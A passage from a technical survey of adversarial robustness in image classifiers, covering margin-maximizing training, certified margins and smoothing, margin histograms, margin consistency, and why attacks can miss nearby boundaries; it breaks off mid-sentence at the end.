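MMA training omits the division by the input gradient's norm. In DyART, this division can easily matter more than the exponential. Suppose an image with a margin of 4/255 has a gradient norm of 50 at its boundary point, while one with a margin of 12/255 has a norm of 25. Their coefficients are $0.954/50=0.019$ and $0.868/25=0.035$. The image with the larger margin gets 1.8 times the coefficient of the other, because the same rise in the logit margin moves its boundary twice as far.

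In DyART, as in MMA training, misclassified images contribute only the cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. If leaving them unperturbed reduces robustness, as the MART experiment suggests, DyART has the same problem as MMA training.

Most of the computation goes into the boundary search. By Croce and Hein's count, each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and, with the soft margin, one backward pass. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, a 20-iteration search takes as long as 80 forward passes. Ten steps of PGD, the attack in standard adversarial training, take as long as 30. The search therefore takes about 2.7 times as long as the attack, before counting the projections and the extra gradients at the boundary points. Without the soft margin, each iteration would need ten backward passes, and the search would take as long as 440 forward passes.

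*Does simple trump complex?* calls DyART "very computationally expensive" even on VGG-16, an older network chosen to limit computation. The first search for good settings ran DyART for only three epochs after each burn-in, and only the ten best settings were given a full run.

### Whether fewer margins shrink

Xu and colleagues report that DyART alleviates the conflicting dynamics in experiments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. This is plausible because, if the search finds the true nearest boundary point, an image's own margin term can only push the boundary away from that image. In standard adversarial training, an image's own loss is not guaranteed to do this once the budget exceeds the margin.

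The exponential cost is a less convincing explanation. In the two-image example, DyART's weights of 0.954 and 0.868 would make the margins of 4/255 and 12/255 change at rates of $-0.78$ and 2.43. The smaller margin would still shrink, though a little more slowly than under equal weights. With $\alpha=3$ on the 0-to-1 scale, most of any reduction in conflict probably comes from training at the boundary point and from excluding images with margins above the threshold. Running DyART with a linear cost and the same threshold would test this.

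## Training a provable lower bound on the margin

MMA training and DyART increase a distance found by a search, which may overestimate the true margin. The alternative is to increase a provable lower bound on the margin, called the certified margin. If an image's certified margin grows from 0.1 to 0.2, its true margin is at least 0.2, whatever attacks people invent later.

The provable lower bound on an ordinary network's margin is close to zero, so training has to make the network easier to analyse as well as more robust. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that neither property implies the other. A linear classifier has an exact formula for its margin, but that margin can be tiny, and a deep network may resist every small perturbation even though no one can prove it.

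### Linear regions

A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units stay active. Each region has flat sides, on which the value entering some hidden unit is zero. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) turned the linearized distance into a certificate by also measuring the distance to the region's border.

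Let $u_i(x)$ be the value that enters hidden unit $i$. It is linear inside the region, so the distance to the nearest side has the same form as the margin of a linear classifier:

$$d_B(x)=\min_i\frac{|u_i(x)|}{\|\nabla_x u_i(x)\|_q}.$$

Here $d_D(x)$ is the smallest linearized distance over the rival classes. If $d_D\le d_B$, the nearest tie lies inside the region and $d_D$ is the exact margin. If $d_B<d_D$, no decision boundary lies within $d_B$ of the image, so the margin is at least $d_B$. The smaller of the two distances is therefore always a provable lower bound on the margin.

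For example, let the logit margin along a line be $\varphi(t)=2-\max(0,t)-3\max(0,t-1)$, with the input at $t=0.5$. The two units switch at 0 and 1, so $d_B=0.5$. The logit margin at the input is 1.5 and the slope is $-1$, which gives a linearized distance of 1.5. But the slope steepens to $-4$ beyond $t=1$, so the decision boundary is at $t=1.25$. The true margin is therefore 0.75, half the linearized distance. The certificate of 0.5 is valid but smaller than the true margin.

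A hinge on the linearized distance with a target of 1 would ignore this input. The maximum margin regularizer (MMR) adds a second hinge for the border:

$$\text{MMR}(x)=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big),$$

where $\bar d_D$ is the signed version of $d_D$, negative for misclassified images, and $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are the targets. With both targets at 1, the input has a penalty of 0.5, all of it from the border. Suppose training moves the switching points to $-1.5$ and $2.5$ without changing the function near the input. Then $d_B$ is 2, the penalty is zero, and the linearized distance of 1.5 is now the exact margin.

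In practice, Croce and colleagues average the penalty over several of the nearest borders and boundaries, using fewer as training goes on, and add this average to the cross-entropy loss.

Adding the border term raises the certified margin but sometimes reduces the margin itself. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, the average certified l2 margin was 0.69 with both terms and 0.35 with the boundary term alone, while Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average length of 1.69 in both cases. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, adding the border term raised the average certified margin from 0.31 to 0.50, but the average length of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations fell from 1.30 to 0.85.

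The certificate is exact more often for some networks than for others. For a network with one hidden layer, Croce and colleagues found the exact l2 margin of 12,596 out of 12,630 traffic-sign images. They almost never found it for their convolutional networks, presumably because those networks have many more units and the nearest border is very close.

They therefore certified the convolutional networks with two outside verifiers, a convex relaxation by Wong and Kolter and a mixed-integer solver. Large regions speed up the solver because fewer units can switch within the budget. The solver needed almost 2,000 minutes for 1,000 MNIST images on an ordinary network, and 35 to 79 minutes on networks trained with MMR.

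Wong and Kolter train networks by minimizing a bound on the worst-case loss, derived from their relaxation. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an l-infinity budget of 2/255, measured on 1,000 images.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MMR | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
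| Wong and Kolter | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

For the adversarially trained network, 36% of the images were neither successfully attacked nor certified, which is the gap between the last two columns. Adding MMR cuts this share to 6.3% but lowers clean accuracy by 8 points. Wong and Kolter's network has a higher certified accuracy than the adversarially trained network has under attack, so at this small budget, training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy but need not lower accuracy under attack. On MNIST at 0.1, even the loss in clean accuracy nearly disappears. MMR with adversarial training reached 98.8% on clean images and 96.4% both under attack and certified, while adversarial training alone reached 99.2% on clean images, 97.0% under attack and 0% certified.

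### Lipschitz-margin training

The Lipschitz certificate divides the logit margin by $L$, a limit on how much the logit margin can change per unit of l2 distance. It does not use regions. If the whole vector of logits has Lipschitz constant $C$, then $L=\sqrt2\,C$.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, build this bound into the loss. They choose a target radius $c$, add $\sqrt2\,cC$ to the logit of every class except the true one, and compute the usual loss on the altered logits. The true class still has the largest logit only if the certified margin exceeds $c$. For an image with a logit margin of 2 in a network with $C=10$, a target of 0.1 adds 1.41 to the other logits and reduces the margin to 0.59. A target of 0.2 adds 2.83, which makes the margin negative, so the loss treats the image as misclassified.

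Scaling up the logits doesn't help, so the network has to raise its logit margins relative to $C$. If the target is too large to reach this way, the best solution is a constant function.

Tsuzuku and colleagues bound $C$ by multiplying the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. They estimate each spectral norm by repeatedly applying the layer to a vector. One repetition per training step is enough, and it takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

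The product of the layer norms is often far too large because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, with a ReLU in between. Each layer has norm 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together never lengthen a vector.

On a small network for images of 28 by 28 pixels, the method raised the median certified l2 margin from 0.012 to 1.02. Most of that 85-fold increase came from a tighter bound. DeepFool's median perturbation on the ordinary network had length 0.97, about 80 times the certified margin. On the network trained with the method, the median ratio of DeepFool's perturbation to the certified margin was 1.72, which implies a perturbation length of roughly 1.8, less than double the original.

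The margins did grow, though, and the evidence is close to a proof. DeepFool's successful attacks show that the ordinary network's median margin is at most 0.97, while the certificates show that the new network's is at least 1.02. Attacks alone could not have shown this, because they give only upper bounds on the margin.

Larger networks were harder to certify. On a 16-layer wide residual network for photographs of house numbers, the median certificate was 0.029. Accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack of length 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. The certificates guarantee almost none of that gain in robustness.

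### Maximizing the certified radius

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, put the certified margin itself in the loss. They compute a separate constant $L_{yj}$ for each logit difference $f_y-f_j$, which gives

$$r(x)=\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{L_{yj}}.$$

This is Hein and Andriushchenko's bound, but with a limit on the slope everywhere instead of the steepest slope within a ball around the image. Training minimizes cross-entropy plus a decreasing function of a smooth lower bound on $r$. The idea of prioritizing small margins comes from Xu and colleagues, but this method doesn't need to search for the boundary.

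They also tighten the constants. A ReLU is the average of its input and its input's absolute value. For two layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ with a ReLU between them, the first half of this average passes through the single matrix $W_2W_1$, whose norm we can compute directly. The bound becomes

$$\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

In the example with norms of 2, the two matrices cancel, so the bound is $0.5+2=2.5$ instead of 4. The true value is 1. On one of their MNIST networks, the simple product gives an average constant of 266 for a pair of classes, and the new method gives 64, which allows larger certificates without changing the network. Using $\sqrt2\,C$ for every pair would give a much looser constant of 420, even with the new method.

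| Dataset and l2 radius | Training | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Standard | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Standard | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Standard | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

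The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, which differ by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on MNIST. A stronger attack than PGD might narrow both gaps by lowering the upper bound. The CIFAR-10 radius is also small, at 36/255 (about 0.14) compared with the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Fazlyab and colleagues describe their Tiny-ImageNet result as on par with the state of the art, but the best earlier method in their comparison certified 23.4%.

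Randomized smoothing avoids Lipschitz constants by certifying a different classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that a base network gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image. If the true class wins with probability $p_y$ and the runner-up has probability $p_j$, the certified l2 margin is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(p_j)\big),$$

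where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.58. The probabilities come from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence.

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trains the base network to increase this radius. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so *MACER* replaces it with the average class probabilities over 16 noisy copies of each image. A hinge on the radius stops the gradients of $\Phi^{-1}$ from exploding as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

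On CIFAR-10, the network with noise level $\sigma=0.25$ had 81% accuracy without an attacker, and its certified accuracy was 59% at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1. With $\sigma=0.5$, these figures were 66%, 53% and 38%. More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to recognize. At $\sigma=0.25$, the average certified radius was 0.556, slightly above the 0.538 of a method that trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples. Training took 62 hours, compared with 83 for that method.

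### What a proof costs

These radii are hard to compare directly with the standard l-infinity budget of 8/255, but a perturbation of that size on CIFAR-10 has an l2 length of at most 1.74, so an l2 certificate of 1.75 covers it. The MACER network with $\sigma=1$ certifies 22% of test images at that radius and has a clean accuracy of 45%. The leaderboard's models average 53.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the best reaches 73.7%.

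Not all of this gap comes from requiring a proof. The MACER network dates from 2020 and was trained for robustness to l2 perturbations. The gap is much smaller in l2. MACER with $\sigma=0.5$ certifies 46% of images at radius 0.75, and the CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues trained with DDN resists their three attacks on at most half of the images at length 0.82.

Recent work has concentrated on networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so multiplying the layers' norms no longer inflates the bound. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters and improved little when made larger. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has between 1 and 2 billion parameters and improves certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at l2 radius 1. Hu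 and colleagues also claim the best clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 among such methods.

Even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certificate is useful only if the logit margins are large. For a two-class score with this constant, the certificate equals the input-space margin only if the score falls at a rate of 1 all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed for this, whose score is the signed distance to the boundary.

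Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that smoothing still needs hundreds to thousands of forward passes per prediction, Lipschitz networks still lose clean accuracy, and bounds for standard pretrained networks are still too loose to prove anything.

They use the same inequality to detect attacks instead. If a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ changes the label, the perturbed input lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, so the new label's lead is at most $L\epsilon$. Rejecting every input with a lead of $L\epsilon$ or less therefore catches all successful attacks of that size, but it also rejects many clean images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with $\epsilon=0.5$, a version that estimates $L$ locally rejected 93.6% of clean images. After l2 adversarial training, it rejected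 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

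## How margins are distributed in standard and robust networks

Certified margins are usually far smaller than the true margins, so researchers use attacks to measure how margins are distributed. They have found that nearly every image lies very close to the decision boundary of a standard network, and that adversarial training moves some images much farther from the boundary than others.

### Making a margin histogram

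To make a margin histogram, we run a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the shortest successful perturbation, on each image in a sample, then count how many perturbation lengths fall into each interval. Ding and colleagues used DDN, which adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately, with 1,000 steps per image. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) ran FAB on all 10,000 CIFAR test images, with no limit on perturbation length.

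Researchers differ in how they treat misclassified images. Ding and colleagues give them a margin of zero, and Jiang and colleagues leave them out. Ngnawé and colleagues measure the distance to any change in the predicted label, so a confidently misclassified image can have a large value. The choice affects comparisons between networks. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with an l2 budget of 2.5 has a mean margin of 1.19 over all images, compared with 0.80 for one with a budget of 0.5. Over correctly classified images alone, the means are about 1.83 and 0.90. The first mean rises more because the network with the larger budget misclassifies many more images.

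Each recorded length is an upper bound on the margin, so any error shifts the histogram to the right. The size of this shift depends on how well the attack works on the particular network.

Robust accuracy figures from Ding and colleagues show that the error in estimated margins can vary by network and by budget. They compared MMA-3.0, trained with MMA and a threshold of 3.0, with PGD-1.5, trained with PGD and a shared budget of 1.5. At an l2 budget of 2.0, white-box PGD left MMA-3.0 with 22.1% robust accuracy and PGD-1.5 with 20.2%. Adding perturbations made for other networks lowered these figures to 17.9% and 20.1%, which reversed the ranking. At a budget of 0.5, the extra attacks made almost no difference to either network, so the small margins in a histogram are probably more reliable than the large ones.

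To check their FAB distances, Ngnawé and colleagues compared each network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 with the share of images that were correctly classified and had a measured margin above 8/255. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 networks. The agreement is good, but the comparison tests the distribution at only one budget.

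### Typical margins and their spread

Ding and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives the l2 lengths of the perturbations it found, with zero for images that were misclassified before the attack.

| Network | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 95.1% |
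| PGD-0.5 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 89.2% |
| PGD-1.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 | 83.8% |
| PGD-1.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 | 1.11 | 76.0% |
| PGD-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 65.2% |
| MMA-1.0 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 88.4% |
| MMA-3.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 | 81.2% |

The standard network's median margin is only 0.08. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, changes each by about 0.4/255, which is less than an image file can record. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 raises the median more than ninefold but lowers clean accuracy by 6 percentage points.

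Larger training budgets mostly widen the distribution. Between PGD-0.5 and PGD-2.5, the upper quartile rises from 1.21 to 2.10 while the lower quartile falls from 0.32 to zero. The median hardly changes above a budget of 1.0. The mean rises throughout, so reporting it alone would hide the growing share of images with zero margin.

Standard networks have much larger margins on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The median margin on MNIST is 1.57 with standard training, 2.43 with PGD training at a budget of 2.0, and 2.72 with MMA training at a threshold of 6.0. The improvement is less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10.

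### Images that training gives up on

Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images after every training epoch. Nearly all the margins were close to zero at the start, and the average grew under both PGD-2.5 and MMA-3.0. But under PGD-2.5 a large group stayed near zero, while other margins grew beyond 2.5. At the end of training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05 for PGD-2.5, compared with 20.4% for MMA-3.0.

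They conclude that PGD training enlarges the margins of easy images and "gives up" on hard ones. This fits their theorem, which gives no guarantee for an image whose margin is smaller than the budget. The difference is about 87 images out of 500, far more than chance would explain.

Most of the images with margins near zero are probably misclassified. PGD-2.5 misclassifies 34.8% of the full test set and MMA-3.0 misclassifies 17.9%, and each figure is close to that model's share of training margins below 0.05. If the models' error rates on the training set are similar to those on the test set, the histograms differ at the low end mainly because PGD-2.5 is much less accurate.

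The comparison also uses the largest l2 budget that Ding and colleagues tried for PGD training. PGD-1.0 has slightly better clean accuracy than MMA-3.0, and its lower-quartile margin is larger, at 0.30 compared with 0.21. Training with a shared budget therefore doesn't have to sacrifice the hard images if the budget is small enough. MMA training's advantage is that a threshold of 3.0 does much less damage than a shared budget of 2.5.

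### From a histogram to a robustness curve

Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images in the histogram with margins above $\epsilon$, counting misclassified images as zero. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers robust accuracy by the share of images whose margins lie between those values. On the 500 training images, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.05 would therefore be about 62% for PGD-2.5 and 80% for MMA-3.0.

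Two curves can cross and still have the same area under them, and so the same mean margin. For example, PGD-1.5 and MMA-3.0 have mean margins of 1.11 and 1.09. Here is their accuracy on the full test set under white-box and transfer attacks combined.

| l2 budget | PGD-1.5 | MMA-3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 75.80% | 82.11% |
| 0.5 | 62.70% | 64.22% |
| 1.0 | 48.32% | 46.41% |
| 1.5 | 33.72% | 30.23% |
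| 2.0 | 20.07% | 17.85% |
| 2.5 | 9.91% | 8.73% |

MMA-3.0 has higher robust accuracy at the usual budget of 0.5, and PGD-1.5 has higher robust accuracy at budgets of 1.0 and above. MMA-3.0 has fewer images with zero margin, but PGD-1.5 has more with large margins. A second MMA-3.0 network, trained with a different random seed, was only 0.9 points ahead at 0.5, so the exact budget at which PGD-1.5 overtakes MMA-3.0 is uncertain. The choice between them depends on which budgets matter in the application, and neither the mean margin nor robust accuracy at a single budget is enough to decide it.

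### Margins along different directions

The margin measures distance in the worst direction. We can also restrict the attacker to a subspace $S$, a chosen set of directions, and look for the shortest successful perturbation inside it. For a linear classifier, the l2 distance is

$$d_S(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|P_S w\|_2},$$

where $P_S w$ is the part of $w$ that lies in the subspace. With $w=(3,4)$ and a score of 10, the margin is 2. An attacker who may change only the first coordinate needs a perturbation of 3.33, and one who may change only the second needs 2.5. A directional margin is never smaller than the ordinary margin, and it is infinite if the classifier ignores the subspace altogether.

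Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured these distances in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), using a version of DeepFool confined to a subspace. They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the others contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers had learned to be nearly insensitive to the noise, with a median margin of 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 in the other 99 dimensions together.

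For images, they used the discrete cosine transform, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). Standard MNIST and ImageNet networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across frequencies.

The data, more than the architecture, seem to determine this pattern. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained again, the margins on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped too. When they removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, a network trained on the blurred images had large margins in those frequencies, and its accuracy on the original images was only about 3% lower. But a network trained on the originals classified 27.45% of the blurred images correctly, so it had been relying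 on fine texture.

Adversarial training raised margins across the whole spectrum, most of all in the high frequencies. This is surprising because the standard network's high-frequency margins on ImageNet were already much larger than the training perturbations, and the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 contained hardly any high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that perturbing the training images slightly in some directions can make a network stop using features in others.

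DeepFool tends to overshoot, sometimes badly on adversarially trained networks, so the size of these increases is uncertain. The searches also ignored the permitted range of pixel values, so some of the larger distances may not correspond to real images. These problems affect the frequency-swapping result less, because it depends on the pattern of margins within a network.

### Excess margin

An image with a margin of 30/255 contributes no more to robust accuracy at 8/255 than one with a margin of 9/255, and moving the boundary that far from one image may cause another to be misclassified. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin along certain adversarial directions by more than robustness requires. They argue that this excess is one reason adversarial training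 lowers clean accuracy.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled examples that lie farther out along the adversarial direction, to limit how far training pushes the boundary away. They report a notable improvement in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. If they are right, enlarging every margin as much as possible is the wrong aim, and a threshold like the one in MMA training helps avoid excessive margins as well as saving effort.

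An experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues shows how easily a network can acquire a large margin in one direction. They took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% test accuracy, replaced 100 training images with their DeepFool adversarial examples under the original labels, and continued training. Around those 100 images, the boundary moved much farther away in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

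### Whether the logit margin ranks images correctly

A minimum-norm attack takes many passes through the network, while computing the logit margin takes one. The logit margin could be used to find the images closest to the boundary, even though it isn't a distance. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if sorting images by logit margin gives the same order as sorting them by input-space margin.

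They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable images with the logit margin. If the two orders agree, then for any budget there is a logit-margin threshold that separates the vulnerable images from the rest. If the orders disagree about a pair of images, we can choose a budget between their input margins, so that only one image is vulnerable. That image has the higher logit margin, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

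Ngnawé and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of image pairs that the two margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.75 means that the margins agree on the order of about 87.5% of pairs. Seventeen of the 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks they tested had values between 0.68 and 0.82, and all 13 CIFAR-100 networks had values between 0.74 and 0.85. Networks with higher robust accuracy were not more consistent.

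The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 were the networks trained to enlarge input-space margins. MMA-32 had a $\tau$ of 0.28, and the DyART network of Xu and colleagues had 0.43. For both networks, using the logit margin to catch 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 would also flag 83% of the robust ones, compared with between 13% and 33% for the other CIFAR-10 networks.

The logit margin equals the input-space margin multiplied by the average slope of the logit margin along the shortest path to the boundary. Images therefore rank in the same order by either margin when their slopes are similar. An image with an input-space margin of 4/255 and a slope of 100 has a logit margin of 1.57, while an image with an input-space margin of 8/255 and a slope of 40 has a logit margin of only 1.25, although it is twice as far from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that distances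 in the last hidden layer of margin-consistent networks are roughly proportional to distances in the input space.

Training with the same perturbation budget for every image may keep the slopes similar, because a steep slope near any image means a high loss within that budget. MMA training and DyART don't penalize steep slopes in this way. They raise the logit margin at the boundary point and separately reward confidence on the clean image, no matter how close the boundary is. Slopes could therefore be steep near images with small margins, though this is only a conjecture.

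Errors in the measured margins could also lower $\tau$, but they can't be the whole explanation. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images to predict the margin from the last hidden layer, and $\tau$ rose to 0.57 for MMA-32 and 0.62 for DyART. The hidden layer therefore contains information about the distance to the decision boundary that the logit margin doesn't capture.

These results partly support weighting methods such as MAIL, which use the network's output to judge how vulnerable an image is. After a network has trained with the same perturbation budget for every image, its output ranks most images correctly by vulnerability. Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test whether this also holds early in training, when the image weights start to matter.

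Later work has extended the idea to medical images without testing it in input space. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports Kendall correlations between the features and the logits of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation on microscope slides of lung tumours. The last layer is linear, so we would expect the two to agree fairly well even if neither tracked the input-space margin.

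### Why ordinary training leaves small margins

For a linear classifier on separable data, prolonged training by gradient descent with the logistic loss leads to the same boundary as a support vector machine. Gradient descent also favours large margins in deep networks, but these are not input-space margins.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases has this property. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient descent increases a smoothed version of the normalized logit margin,

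$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i\phi(x_i,\theta)}{\|\theta\|_2^{L}},$$

where $\phi$ is the logit margin. In the limit, the direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing this ratio. In a linear classifier without a bias, the denominator is the norm of $w$, so the ratio is the smallest l2 margin. In a deep network, the size of the weights is a poor guide to how steeply the logits change with the input.

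An example shows how much the two margins can differ. The training set has 100 points of length 1, all at right angles to one another, with 50 in each class. Network A has two hidden units. Each sums the input's dot products with the training points of one class, and the score is the difference between the two sums. Network B has a separate unit for each training point $x_i$, which computes $\max(0,x_i\cdot x-\tfrac12)$ and adds twice that value to the score of its class. Both networks give every training point a logit margin of 1.

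| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 28 | 447 |
| Normalized logit margin | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| Input-space margin (l2) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Network B has five times the input-space margin of network A, but its normalized logit margin is 16 times smaller because it needs many more weights. Network A is vulnerable because the effect of a small step against all the points of one class and towards all the points of the other adds up over 100 overlaps. With 10,000 points, network A's input-space margin would shrink to 0.01, while network B's would stay at 0.5.

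In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved a result for two-layer ReLU networks and certain high-dimensional data with nearly perpendicular points. Every such network that satisfies the conditions of Lyu and Li is vulnerable to small l2 perturbations, even though robust networks exist that classify the training data correctly. The theorem doesn't directly explain the margins on CIFAR-10, because photographs aren't nearly perpendicular and practical networks are deeper, but it shows that maximizing the normalized logit margin isn't enough to guarantee robustness.

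Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed a similar preference in a deeper network. In one of their artificial datasets, a flat boundary could separate the classes with a margin of 1, and a striped boundary could separate them with a margin of 5. The network learned the flat boundary. It learned the striped one only when the researchers made the separation across the flat boundary much smaller. The researchers suspect that training tends to put all the points of a class into one connected region.

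### What margins predict about test accuracy

Jiang and colleagues tested whether margins on the training set predict the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. They measured linearized distances at the input and at three hidden layers, and divided each layer's distances by the overall spread of its values so that rescaling a layer would not affect the results. They summarized each distribution with five statistics, including the median and quartiles, and used a linear formula to predict the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

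On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the predictions correlated very strongly with the true gap and did much better than theoretical bounds based on the weights. However, much of the information seems to come from the hidden layers. Jiang and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with test accuracies of 55.2% and 85.1%, both with training accuracy close to 100%. The more accurate network had larger normalized margins at the hidden layers but slightly smaller margins at the input.

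Adversarial training also shows that larger input-space margins don't guarantee better test accuracy. PGD-2.5 has 13 times the mean margin of the standard network, but its clean accuracy is 30 points lower.

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, agree that input-space margins generally don't predict generalization, but found that they do when the search for the boundary is confined to the directions in which the training data vary most. On a public benchmark of trained networks, these constrained margins usually predicted generalization better than hidden-layer margins did. A plausible reason is that new images differ from the training images mainly along those directions, so an attacker can exploit a nearby boundary in any other direction, but it rarely causes an error on an ordinary test image.

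## Why an attack can miss a nearby boundary

When an attack fails on an image, either the boundary is far away or the attack searched badly. Some training methods make attacks search badly without moving the boundary. In *Does simple trump complex?*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a linearized-distance loss classified 49.26% of test images correctly under an improved version of PGD and 0.13% under AutoAttack, both with a budget of 8/255. Almost every image therefore had a margin below 8/255, and the improved PGD missed the nearby boundary for about half of them.

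### Flattening the network around the data

A linearized-distance loss favors small input gradients, and flattening the network in this way can send an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the logit margin along one pixel value is $\varphi(t)=1-50t$, with the image at $t=0$. The boundary is at $t=0.02$, and the linearized distance is also 0.02. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) increases $t$ and crosses the boundary.

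Now suppose training reshapes the function so that it rises with a slope of 0.1 until $t=0.01$, then falls linearly to zero at $t=0.02$. The boundary hasn't moved, but the linearized distance has grown from 0.02 to 10. Because the slope at the image is now positive, FGSM moves left, away from the boundary. PGD without a random start does the same, however many steps it takes.

A random start inside the budget lands to the right of 0.01 about a third of the time, and PGD then succeeds. A few restarts are enough for one pixel value, but if ten values all had to start on the correct side, only about one start in 50,000 would work.

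The loss of a network with masked gradients can also be steep near the data. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss of such networks along the gradient direction and found that it rose sharply close to the image, then fell rapidly. A single large step overshoots the rise. One network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 classified 71.0% of clean images correctly, 77.0% after FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% after FGSM at 16/255. Under 25 steps of PGD, its accuracy was zero at both budgets.

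### Large logits and lost gradients

Elsayed and colleagues treat the gradient norm as a constant during backpropagation, so training no longer directly rewards making the gradient smaller. But their update still increases the logits, and large logits can cause an attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient to fail.

If one rival class $j$ is far ahead of the others, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

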